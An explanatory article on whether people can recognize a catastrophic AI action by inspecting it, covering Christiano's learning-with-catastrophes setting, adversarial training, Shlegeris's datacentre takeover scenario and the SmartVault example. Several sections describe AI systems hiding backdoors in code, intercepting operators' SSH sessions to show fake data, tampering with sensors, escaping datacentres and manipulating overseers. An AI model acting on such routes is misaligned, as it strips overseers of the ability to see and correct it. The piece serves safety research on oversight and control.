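# Can people recognize a catastrophic AI action by inspecting it?

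## What it means to recognize a catastrophic action on inspection

AI agents edit software, send messages, order supplies and run experiments. The people responsible for them have to check these actions, often without waiting to see the results, because some harm cannot be undone. Several plans for making powerful AI safe therefore depend on a person being able to tell whether an action is catastrophic by examining it, either after the AI proposes it or after the AI takes it.

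Researchers disagree about whether people can recognize a catastrophic AI action by inspecting it. Some think people can do this well enough, some think inspection cannot show whether an action is catastrophic, and some think people can do it only with help from other AI systems. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words, starting with "catastrophic", to mean different things.

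### An action that must not happen even once

In ordinary speech a catastrophe is a very large disaster, and lawmakers use the word in much the same way. *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on developers of the largest AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that harm must come from a single incident.

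The technical sense has no such threshold. A catastrophic action is one so bad that it must not happen even once, however well the system behaves otherwise. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses this sense when it defines a behavior as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. A customer-service system that gets one refund in a thousand wrong may still be worth having, but a system that copies itself to servers outside its developers' control one day in a thousand is not, because its good behavior on the other 999 days can't make up for it.

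So an action can be catastrophic before anyone is hurt. Suppose an AI makes a small change to the software of the datacentre it runs on, giving itself administrator rights over every machine there. The change may take only ten lines of code and do no immediate harm, but the people in charge may no longer be able to stop what the AI does next. People can disagree about exactly which actions count as catastrophic (ARC would not count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian), and in experiments researchers choose a definition that suits the test.

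A workable definition of a catastrophic action must be broad enough that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes this condition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The definition must also be narrow enough that a useful system can always avoid what it covers. ARC assumes that developers can find a useful system that never sets off the catastrophe detector, but no useful delivery system could pass if every delayed parcel counted as a catastrophe.

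### Judging the action without waiting for the results

Inspecting an action means judging it from its content and context, without waiting for its consequences. Context matters because a command to wipe a disk is routine when the machine is being scrapped, but disastrous if the disk holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records. ARC therefore allows that a judge may need to see the request as well as the AI's response.

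The overseer, the person or team responsible for judging what an AI system does, may inspect an action before it runs. Inspecting early is useful because the overseer can still stop the action. But as ARC points out, blocking an output in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if the system has no safe action to fall back on.

The overseer may instead read a transcript afterwards, which records what the system observed and did in one episode. A transcript usually holds more evidence than a proposal because it also shows how the environment responded. But the action has already happened, so a verdict can only help to contain the damage and to prevent the next such action by retraining the system or switching it off.

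Judging an action by its results differs from both of these, and people have to rely on inspection when the results would come too late. The interviewer Daniel Filan illustrates why people might want to judge by results with an example in which Amazon hires a robot as chief executive and has to reward it for decisions that serve the company's long-run profit. The people rewarding it could not make those decisions themselves and cannot be sure of their evaluations. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that people could evaluate many such decisions tolerably well if they could look many years ahead and if nothing were optimizing against their evaluation. He thought both conditions were missing for much of what people want from AI.

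### Christiano's setting

Christiano gave the assumption an exact form in 2016, in a setting that he called learning with catastrophes. It works like this:

1. An agent acts in an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode yields a transcript, τ, and a reward, r, between 0 and 1.
2. During training the developers can consult a judge, who says of any transcript whether it is catastrophic. Christiano's word was "oracle", and his example was a quality-assurance analyst. The judge can rule on invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has touched the world at all.
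3. During deployment the agent cannot consult the judge, because there is no time for an analyst to review each step.
4. The first catastrophic transcript in deployment counts as failure, whatever the agent earned before it.
5. Two numbers describe how well a method does: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no such failure occurs.

The judge evaluates the agent's conduct. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision, and only if its observations were plausible ones that people had a right to expect it to handle. If the judge condemned every transcript that ended in disaster, no agent could pass, however careful, because an environment could always supply a disaster regardless of what the agent did. The judge therefore has to ask something closer to whether the agent could have known, given what it could observe,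 that its actions would cause something terrible. For example, if an AI designs a bridge that falls in an unforeseeable earthquake, the collapse is a disaster in the everyday sense, but the AI has not taken a catastrophic action.

With unlimited access to the judge, it would be easy in principle to train an agent to avoid catastrophic actions. Developers would run the agent in every possible environment, give each catastrophic transcript a reward of −1, train on it, and repeat until no such transcript appeared. This process would eventually end if the agent were a competent learner. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially, so developers can't search them all. Instead, they do a partial search for inputs on which the model fails and train it on what they find, which is called adversarial training.

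Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, applied the same structure to language models. They assume an oversight process that can detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples during training but may cost too much to use on every example in deployment. In their illustration, people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. Christiano left the judge out of deployment because of time rather than money, but in both cases the system has to apply the judge's standard on its own.

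The setting treats the judge's verdict of "catastrophic" as correct by definition, with no outside check. If the judge passes a catastrophic action, that action never enters the training data as a failure. Christiano wrote that a human might serve as judge for weak systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. For powerful systems, he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the system being trained.

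### Low stakes and high stakes

The damage from a bad verdict depends on how much harm a single decision can do. On this basis, Christiano in 2021 divided alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, into low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts, and high-stakes if a few decisions can do irreversible harm.

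In the formal version, ρ (rho) is a bound on how much value any single decision can lose compared with the best alternative, assuming the system behaves well from then on. The delay before retraining, counted in decisions, is k, and T is the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to keep the system's total loss, relative to an aligned model, within O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant factor". Christiano added that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. This product is the exposure, the most that the system can lose before its developers retrain it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses his definition, including this condition.

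For example, an AI might order stock for a chain of shops, where a bad order wastes at most $10 and the developers retrain the system on its mistakes 100 orders later. The exposure ρk is then $1,000. Over a million orders, √T is 1,000, so the bound (ignoring the constant) is $1 million, or $1 per order, compared with $10 million if every order wasted the full $10. Over 100 million orders, the bound rises only to $10 million, or 10 cents per order, because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

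Now suppose a single order in the same system could lose $10 billion. With the same delay, the exposure is $1 trillion. Even if the developers retrain after every order, the exposure is still $10 billion, all of which could be lost on the first mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a different goal for such settings, which is to avoid even a single catastrophic failure during deployment. They call this high-stakes reliability.

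The √T result also assumes a perfect training objective, which in practice means a judge who is right, because retraining doesn't correct mistakes that nobody recognizes. Even then, the proof covers only a well-behaved class of models that excludes neural networks, though Christiano argued informally that something similar should hold for them. Buhl and colleagues add a term for error and write the bound as O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after training. The new term grows in proportion to T. In the example of the shops, an error rate of 1% adds $100,000 over a million orders, which is small compared with the other term. Over 100 million orders it adds $10 million, as much as the other term, and beyond that it is the larger of the two.

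Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on both the AI and its surroundings. Buhl and colleagues describe a research agent that works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and hands back something like a scientific paper, after which its developers reset the datacentre. They argue that serious sabotage there would require many bad actions, more than the agent could take in one period at its error rate. They concede that the low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, a verdict on a single action can matter enormously.

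### Three questions about one action

People who ask whether catastrophic actions are recognizable may be asking whether an action is catastrophic, whether a person who saw it would judge it catastrophic, or whether a catastrophe classifier would predict that judgment. A catastrophe classifier is a cheaper model that developers train to predict such judgments.

The same action can get a different answer at each step. Suppose a coding agent proposes 400 lines of changes to a company's login system. Most of the changes are legitimate cleanup, but two lines far apart combine to let a particular malformed key open every account, including those that control the agent's own training. The action is catastrophic. An engineer reads the change, finds the cleanup sensible, misses the combination and approves it, so the person's answer is no. The classifier has learned that engineers usually reject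 large changes to login code, so it wrongly predicts that this engineer will reject the change. Its answer is yes, which is correct about the action only by luck.

If the classifier flags a backdoor that the engineer missed, developers who score it against her verdicts will record a false alarm. If they then train it to match her verdict, they will teach it to let the backdoor through. A classifier that agrees perfectly with its human judges also repeats their mistakes, so its score doesn't measure whether the judges were right. The classifier can also pass a change with a flaw the engineer would have spotted at once, and the flaw will be missed if nobody shows her the change.

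Buhl and colleagues, whose argument uses a simulated human judge, separate the claim that human judgment has bounded systematic error with respect to reality from the claim that the simulation has bounded systematic error with respect to the human. They focus on systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out over training. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing human verdicts with known answers in a field such as mathematics, though good results there may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. For the second claim, the main concern is that the model playing the judge deliberately misrepresents what a human would say.

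If people misjudge 1% of actions and the classifier disagrees with them on 2%, the classifier is wrong about at most 3%. That is reassuring only if the errors fall on actions where a mistake does no harm, and the overall error rate does not show which actions they fall on.

### Misses, false alarms and rarity

Two separate error rates are more useful than a single one. The miss rate is the share of catastrophic actions that a judge or classifier passes as safe. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags as catastrophic. Both are hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are catastrophic.

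If ten of a million actions are catastrophic, a judge with a 10% miss rate catches nine and misses one. If the judge also has a 1% false-alarm rate, they flag about 10,000 safe actions too, and someone has to find the nine catastrophic ones among them. A judge who called every action safe would be right 99.999% of the time but miss all ten catastrophic ones.

A developer can lower the miss rate by accepting more false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues ran an experiment in which a sentence describing an injury to a fictional character stood in for a catastrophe. The base rate of injuries was 2.4%, and their first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples while flagging about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human labels were treated as correct, so the classifier's figures measure how well it matched people's judgments.

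Real catastrophic actions should be far rarer than 2.4%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and notes that large-scale use can make such events certain to happen eventually. An event of probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). If the probability were one in a billion, developers who sampled a million runs would most likely see no examples, and so couldn't use those runs to test whether a person could recognize one.

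## The view that catastrophic actions are recognizable enough

To train an AI system never to take catastrophic actions, developers need a judge who can recognize them. Several researchers assume that people can do this, given enough time and money, and work on getting the system to keep to the judge's standard when the judge is absent. Their argument depends on the kind of action they expect from a dangerous AI and on how little the judge has to decide about it.

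### Where researchers state the assumption

Ziegler and colleagues included this assumption in their definition of high-stakes reliability, which relies on an oversight process that works on arbitrary new examples. This is demanding because adversarial training produces strange cases that nobody planned for, and the overseer has to judge those correctly too. The overseer also has to judge them safely, since running a suspicious program on a live network to find out what it does may cause the harm they are looking for.

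Ziegler told Filan that alignment has two main difficulties. The first is oversight, or giving the system a good training signal. The second is getting the system to act correctly every time, or nearly every time, once that signal is gone. Ziegler's team worked on the second and assumed the first was solved. He acknowledged that the second depends on the first, since a system trained under poor oversight may learn to fool that oversight.

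Buck Shlegeris, one of Ziegler's co-authors at Redwood Research, makes the same assumption in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* (2022). He supposes that developers have a "catastrophe classifier" they can use, with some resources, to determine whether a proposed action is catastrophically bad. He means the judge itself, not the less resource-intensive model that imitates it. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* relies at one point on acceptability being "a bright enough line" for a trained model to distinguish acceptable actions clearly from unacceptable ones.

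None of this is evidence that people can recognize catastrophic actions. Ziegler's team chose injuries in stories partly because untrained people could recognize them fairly easily, so their experiment did not test that assumption. Shlegeris has reservations about dividing alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes problems. Christiano, who proposed the division, wrote in *Low stakes alignment* that researchers "don't know quite how to formulate catastrophes".

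### Taking over the datacentre

Shlegeris's main argument is about what a typical catastrophic action would look like. He imagines an AI that is powerful and useful but still depends on human researchers. While working on code for the datacentre where it runs, the AI adds a hidden backdoor that gives it full administrative control of all the computers there. It then alters the SSH server, the program staff use to log in remotely, to intercept their commands and the data they see. For the next month the researchers go on improving the AI, unaware that some of what they see is fake. By then the AI is powerful enough to secure its datacentres and build factories openly. Shlegeris thinks that if people die, it is probably at this point.

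He contrasts this with an AI that works out how to build molecular machines, pays someone online to make and mix some proteins, and ends up with nanobots. That would require unknown science, whereas adding a backdoor is relatively easy. The backdoor is also zero-sum in Shlegeris's sense, because it only transfers control over things that already exist, like stealing a computer instead of building one.

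Shlegeris assumes a judge who would recognize the backdoor and does not argue that people would. But his example makes such a judge more plausible, because security engineers already know what root access is and why nobody should acquire it secretly. In the nanobot example, a chemist could read the list of proteins and have no idea what they would do together, because understanding them would require new science.

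The judge also has less to predict. The backdoor is harmful because it gives the AI control of machines that people controlled before, and it does so as soon as the change takes effect. An engineer who understands the change can see who gains control without predicting what will happen over the following month. She also doesn't have to weigh a large benefit against the danger, because the action is zero-sum and the datacentre can get its software update without the backdoor.

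However, an action can be easy to understand but hard to find, like the flaw hidden in 400 lines of login code. Shlegeris's example supports the claim that people would understand the harm, but it doesn't show how often they would spot it.

Timing also matters, because once the AI has altered the SSH server, it can tamper with the records that the overseer reads. People therefore have to recognize the change before it runs or very soon afterwards. Filan raised a related worry with Ziegler, about an AI that steers the world into a situation it never encountered in training and misbehaves only there. Ziegler replied that steering the world for that purpose would already be unacceptable, and that the oversight procedure would have to detect and stop it. Detecting the steering would let people intervene earlier, but they would have to recognize the preparations for a catastrophe before any harm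 was visible.

### Ruling out an action without ranking it

Ruling out a catastrophe is easier than judging how good an action is. Suppose a robot chief executive proposes a new warehouse. To reward the robot properly, someone would have to estimate whether the warehouse will raise profits over the next 20 years. To rule out a catastrophe, they need a narrower check, such as whether the plan puts the company's bank accounts beyond the board's reach. The warehouse may still waste money, but that would be an ordinary bad decision rather than a catastrophe.

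Hubinger counts both honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting as acceptable behavior. Christiano's setting also keeps the reward separate from the judge's verdict. In *Learning with catastrophes*, the goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Someone who is bad at evaluating business plans can therefore still be a good judge of whether an action is catastrophic.

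The overseer can also reject whatever is unclear. Ziegler's contractors could answer "Unsure" when they labeled a story, and his team trained the classifier to treat those cases as injuries. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are catastrophic. The overseer recognizes five of them, finds four puzzling and thinks the last one is harmless. She also finds 99 of the 990 safe actions puzzling. If she rejects only the actions she recognizes as catastrophic, her miss rate is 50%. If she also rejects the puzzling ones, her miss rate falls to 10%, and her false-alarm rate is also 10%. Rejecting unclear actions doesn't stop the catastrophic action that she thinks is harmless.

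The amount of useful work lost to this caution depends on the task. In the injury experiment, the filter rejected 50–60% of the sentences that the story generator proposed, and raters liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered ones. Ziegler agreed with Filan that this was easier because a story can continue in many equally good ways. He guessed that developers could not be so cautious on tasks that require steering toward a particular result, such as winning at Go, without losing a significant amount of performance. People who doubt that inspection can work give this loss much more weight.

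Ziegler also recommended a safety margin. Developers would define true catastrophes narrowly but use a broader definition in training. For instance, the narrow definition might cover an AI gaining root access that nobody had granted it, while the broader one would also cover any change to login code that the overseer could not explain. Misjudging an action that met only the broader definition would lose some useful work but would not let a catastrophe through. Ziegler wished his team had done this with injuries. They had used a broad definition throughout, so they ended up testing their classifier on ambiguous cases that nobody would call a disaster.

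The overseer's other advantage is time. If an AI writes a code change in one minute and three engineers examine it for two eight-hour days, they spend 2,880 times as long on it as the AI did. No company could check every change this way, but it could check a sample during training. Extra time helps most when the action is complicated but uses familiar ideas. The engineers might well untangle the code in two days, but a chemist given two more days would still lack the science needed to understand the nanobots. So this advantage matters most if Shlegeris is right about which kind of action to expect.

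### Catastrophes that require competence

After the injury experiment, Ziegler's team decided they had been studying the wrong kind of failure. Their classifier could miss an injury because it had not understood the sentence. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes this as a failure of capability, because it could happen even in a model with exactly the aims its developers wanted. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would not teach the team much about alignment.

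The catastrophes that most worried Redwood Research, such as an AI hacking into the datacentre and feeding the operators fake data, require great skill. Only a capable system could cause them, and it could also easily avoid doing so. Redwood wrote that such systems "just need to not do it". Driving is different because avoiding every collision takes skill, so even a well-intentioned driver can fail. Redwood called the ease of avoiding catastrophes that require skill one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment.

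The team suggested a version of the experiment closer to this. They would count an injury only if the text described it vividly, and they would train the story generator itself instead of filtering its output. A model too weak to write such a description would almost never fail. Any model that did fail would have to understand something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid writing such descriptions. The team did not claim to know whether the results would be that clear-cut.

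All of this concerns whether an AI can avoid catastrophic actions, not whether a person can recognize them. Redwood said avoiding these catastrophes should be easy for an AI "if given the right incentives", but those incentives come from a judge who can tell when the AI has done something catastrophic. The AI's ability to leave out a backdoor doesn't help if the judge misses a well-hidden one and rewards the work as good.

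Catastrophic actions are somewhat easier to recognize because they require skill. Ziegler said that this kind of failure takes a specific and coherent set of actions that a system is very unlikely to take by accident. An AI might have to find a weakness, exploit it and hide the evidence, and the overseer could notice any of these steps. But an AI with the skill to take over a datacentre may also have the skill to hide what it is doing, as in Redwood's example, where the fake data is there to stop people from noticing.

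### Asking for world-saving actions

An obvious objection to assuming such a good judge is that it would seem to leave little to worry about. If people had an AI that could take over the world in a single action, and a judge they trusted to spot any catastrophic action, they could ask the AI for a few enormously powerful actions that would save the world, such as solving the alignment problem. The judge would check each proposal, and people would carry out the safe ones.

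Shlegeris replied that he was assuming a precarious situation, in which people might lose a lot of control through a few small but crucial changes. He was not assuming an AI powerful enough to take over the world in a few actions. An AI that could not yet defend its datacentre against people might still be able to stop them from finding out what was happening inside, and could then build up its power over many actions. The same AI might be far too weak to save the world on request.

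This reply works because opening a backdoor takes much less ability than rescuing civilization. It also suggests that the judge can be weaker than the objection implies. To approve a world-saving plan, a judge would have to understand it well enough to know that it was safe. A judge who knows computer security and rejects anything unclear could stop the backdoor without being able to approve the plan. But Shlegeris did not defend his assumption this way, and such a judge would not meet Ziegler and colleagues' standard, which covers arbitrary new examples.

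### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Shlegeris's example was too narrow. In the comments on the post, he suggested that the AI might hack a remote server, persuade someone to buy it computing power, convince a researcher that it should have more resources, or threaten someone who could give it power. It would choose whichever plan people were least likely to detect. Someone in the discussion also pointed out that an AI could trade for computing power.

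Shlegeris accepted nearly all of these possibilities. He said they fitted his main point, that the AI takes someone else's resources in a way that stops people from observing or interfering with it. He later wrote that he wished he had described the typical catastrophe as "either escaping from the datacenter or getting root access to it". A year after the post, he still mostly stood by it and thought the two routes were about equally likely.

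Shlegeris said that whether a trade is zero-sum depends on whose resources the AI spends. If the AI buys computers elsewhere with its creators' money, the purchase is zero-sum in the sense that matters, because the creators lose resources that the AI gains. If it produces a ten-trillion-dollar invention and buys the computers with the proceeds, the purchase is less clearly zero-sum. He expected AIs to spend their creators' money in this way before they bought computers with their own earnings.

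The wider description keeps the idea that the AI takes control away from people, but it makes catastrophic actions harder to recognize. Unlike putting a backdoor in a software update, buying servers and asking for more resources are things people legitimately do every day. An overseer who reads a well-argued request for another thousand processors would have to work out what the AI would use them for, and knowing how computers work will not always be enough to do that.

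Habryka also disagreed at a deeper level, because he thought the most likely catastrophe was that a reckless team would give an AI practically root access to its datacentre and control of its own training. Such an AI would not need a backdoor, so there would be no theft for an overseer to catch. Even if people learned to prevent thefts of control, he expected the hard problem to remain, which was stopping further AI development without a system that could itself kill nearly everyone. Such a system might use a bioweapon, nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. He thought preventing the simpler catastrophe was necessary but not sufficient.

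Shlegeris answered that he meant "catastrophic" in the technical sense, and that he was interested in the catastrophes that remain after people have solved scalable oversight, the problem of judging work too difficult for people to evaluate unaided. If people had solved that and were still in control, they could watch closely while the AI took its few enormously powerful actions, so he did not think that much of the remaining danger came from those actions. This answer makes sense within his setting, but it assumes a judge who can evaluate nanotechnology. His backdoor example makes a much smaller claim plausible, that a judge can evaluate ordinary security questions.

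### Recent work

AI control research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers, similarly relies on the assumption that a trusted overseer can recognize a bad action by examining it closely. Other recent work treats accurate judgment as a problem researchers still have to solve. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that the most fundamental problem is ensuring that AIs reject catastrophically dangerous options for going rogue, even though developers can't safely test for this directly. He lists "evaluation accuracy" among the problems that make this harder.

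Carlsmith still holds that ruling out the worst actions is easier than getting everything right. In a related essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that it is most important for AIs to reject options for rogue behavior, which leaves more tolerance for error in their other motivations. But his argument concerns what the AI refuses to do, and its developers still need a way to tell whether it has refused the right things.

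Buhl and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that debate training, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, might be sufficient in low-stakes settings. They mention that it might also work when the stakes are higher if developers had good enough methods for finding the situations in which a system behaves badly. Someone would still have to recognize the bad behavior when it appeared.

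## The view that inspection cannot show whether an action is catastrophic

Even Christiano, who proposed learning with catastrophes, warned that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. Some researchers are more pessimistic and argue that people can't tell from reading an advanced AI's proposal whether it will end in disaster.

In Christiano's setting, a catastrophe that looks harmless also makes it harder to find others like it. His version of adversarial training uses a second AI, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. If the judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic, the agent gets a reward of −1 and the adversary gets +1. If the judge calls it safe, the adversary gets −1. Suppose the adversary invents a situation in which the agent slips a backdoor into a software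 update, and the judge sees nothing wrong. The adversary then loses a point for finding the kind of failure that the developers need to know about. After enough of these verdicts, it will stop inventing such situations, and the developers will be even less likely to notice the problem.

### Tracing an action through the world

The best-known argument against inspection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something changes. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that people can't inspect the output of an artificial general intelligence "to determine whether the consequences will be good". The output has to pass through the real world before it has its effects, and people don't fully know how the real world works. His argument runs roughly like this:

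1. The consequences of an action depend on how the world responds, which people only partly understand.
2. A powerful AI considers options that people would not think of, and its most valuable actions work because of facts that it has discovered and people don't know.
3. To tell whether such an action will turn out well, a person would have to work out its consequences, including the ones that depend on those facts.
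4. People can't work out consequences that depend on facts they don't know.
5. Therefore, people can't tell by inspecting these actions whether they will turn out well.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the AI's most valuable actions rely on facts people don't know. The complexity of the world isn't enough to support it, because people judge decisions like hiring an accountant or approving a bridge reasonably well, even though they only partly understand what will happen.

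Yudkowsky defends this claim for pivotal acts, his term for actions that would greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. He argues that people would need an AI for such an act only if they couldn't carry it out themselves, in which case the AI must know something they don't, even if only that a certain series of steps leads to the result they want.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of showing someone in the thirteenth century an accurate design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. He thinks persuasion could work the same way. People understand their own minds so poorly, in his view, that an AI could manipulate an overseer with a method the overseer wouldn't understand even after seeing it. If so, reading the output may itself be dangerous.

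Yudkowsky's conclusion is about whether the consequences will be good, while an overseer looking for catastrophes only needs to know whether they will be catastrophic. That narrower question can still be hard to answer, because the overseer may not know which dangers to check for. Early refrigeration machines, for example, used poisonous gases such as ammonia. Someone from the thirteenth century could confirm that the air conditioner had no blades and couldn't catch fire, but they would have no reason to ask what would happen if the pipes leaked.

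It helps much more with Shlegeris's backdoor, which needs no unknown science, so Yudkowsky's argument applies better to the nanobots.

Yudkowsky also makes an argument about deception that doesn't require the AI to know any new science. He points out that nobody could guarantee they had understood every effect of a plan written by an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. An AI that understands its situation can likewise choose what people see, so he concludes that people can't rely on its behavior to learn anything it tries to hide. This argument does apply to the backdoor. But it shows only that an equally clever opponent will sometimes succeed, since people do catch fraudsters who are as clever as they are. Whether people would catch enough deceptions depends on how often they make mistakes.

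In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejected Yudkowsky's confidence about how alien an AI's knowledge would be. He thought AIs might understand much the same things as people, only slightly better, or might understand less but have other advantages, such as working much faster. They might also acquire most of their scientific knowledge by a process human scientists would recognize. If so, people could follow much more of an AI's reasoning than Yudkowsky expects.

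However, Christiano did not claim to know this would happen. In a footnote to the same post, he wrote that this recognizable kind of science may be much less efficient than training opaque models of the world. If so, AIs may inevitably understand things that people don't, even if the AIs try to help people do science.

### The diamond in the vault

An overseer who can't follow a plan might hope to look at the results instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this can fail too. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI works as follows:

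1. It considers many possible sequences of actions and predicts what the camera would show after each one.
2. It estimates how a person would rate each predicted video, using a model that its developers trained on people's ratings.
3. It carries out a sequence whose predicted video gets a high rating.

Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated, so people judge the video instead. They rate a video highly if it shows the diamond on its pedestal. The AI can produce such a video by stopping the thief, but also by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. In those cases, the owner still sees what looks like a safe diamond after someone has stolen the real one.

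Yudkowsky's overseer misjudges the plan because they can't predict what it will do. The vault's owner sees a video of the outcome, so they don't have to predict it, but they still misjudge it. The owner also knows exactly what would count as a disaster. Christiano and colleagues stress that the facts the owner is missing are straightforward, since anyone can understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. People can therefore agree completely on which outcomes are catastrophic and still fail to recognize one.

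This can happen even if the AI has no desire to deceive anyone. Suppose it considers 1,000 sequences. In 985 of them the video shows a thief taking the diamond, in ten the diamond is safe, and in five the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place. Only 0.5% of the sequences hide a theft. But people would approve only the 15 in which the diamond appears safe, so an AI that picks one of those at random will choose a hidden theft a third of the time. Searching for sequences that look good therefore makes people much more likely to face the cases they can't judge.

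The owner could install more cameras, have the cameras watch each other, or ask people to look more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are worth taking but don't want to rely on them. The precautions may stop working once a system can carry out sufficiently complicated plans, and nobody can know in advance when that will be. The authors also think something has already gone badly wrong if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

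In the footnote to his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano described an AI that tampers with sensors by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning totally unfamiliar to people. He wrote that people might not recognize the tampering "even if they spent a very long time examining proposed actions".

Developers could also try training the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, since it must have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show afterward. They would train it on easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues worry that instead of reporting what it knows about the diamond, the AI could learn to say what a person would conclude from the video. Both methods give the same answers in the easy cases, so correct answers there don't show which one the AI has learned, but only reporting what it knows would reveal tampering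 that a person would miss. If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the training will favor predicting what a person would conclude, because that method reproduces the mistake.

The vault is a thought experiment from a deliberate search for worst cases, in which one consistent story of failure is enough to reject a training method, however unlikely the story is. The example shows that results can look perfect during a catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate how often a real AI would find a plan with that effect.

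### Whether checking is easier than producing

People often oversee experts who know more than they do, which can work because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, an engineer who could never have invented a battery can charge and discharge it a thousand times and measure how much energy it still holds. Christiano thinks the relative ease of checking is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky. He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", and he called the claim that people couldn't check an AI's major contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

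In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that people think checking an answer is easier than producing one because they consider a biased sample of problems, such as solving equations or guessing passwords, where an answer is hard to find and easy to check. In computer science these problems belong to a class called NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from this class therefore don't show that checking is easier in general.

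Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a single word and end. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. For example, a short program might search for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stop only if it finds one. Checking whether it halts would require knowing whether arithmetic is consistent. Someone checking a program has to deal with whatever they receive and, unlike its writer, can't keep to simple programs they understand.

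In the comments, a critic replied that the checker can reject a case that is too close to judge. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. A defender of Wentworth's point answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for a case that fools the checker completely, and the checker won't reject that case because it won't look borderline.

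Checking also becomes easier if the producer has to supply more information. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else provides. This is compatible with Wentworth's example, in which the checker receives only a program. If the AI also had to supply a proof that its program halts, the overseer could check the proof step by step and reject any program whose proof was missing or too long. But while "this program halts" has an exact meaning, nobody knows how to write "this action is not catastrophic" in a form that a proof could establish.

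The two sides also assume different standards of success. Wentworth's defender said that reviewing scientific papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The defender added that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem meant a death sentence. The critic replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that people can delegate work to AIs as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

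The critic's standard suits low-stakes work. If reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt at fraud, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, which may be enough to expose a dishonest contractor. But the first attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, which is too high if a single success would be catastrophic.

Christiano's appeal to research and development has another limit, because people in those fields do much of their checking by trying things out. An engineer learns how good a battery is by testing it rather than by reading its design. An overseer who has to approve an action before it runs can't test it without a safe copy of the world to test it in. Scientists also find mistakes by reading each other's proofs and papers, which supports part of Christiano's point, but experience with testing doesn't show that inspection is easy.

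Software security gives some support to both sides. Wentworth's defender said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The critic largely agreed, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while someone checking the code has to search everywhere. But the critic had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that even laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. The critic had not come across an attack that was still hard to recognize after being pointed out.

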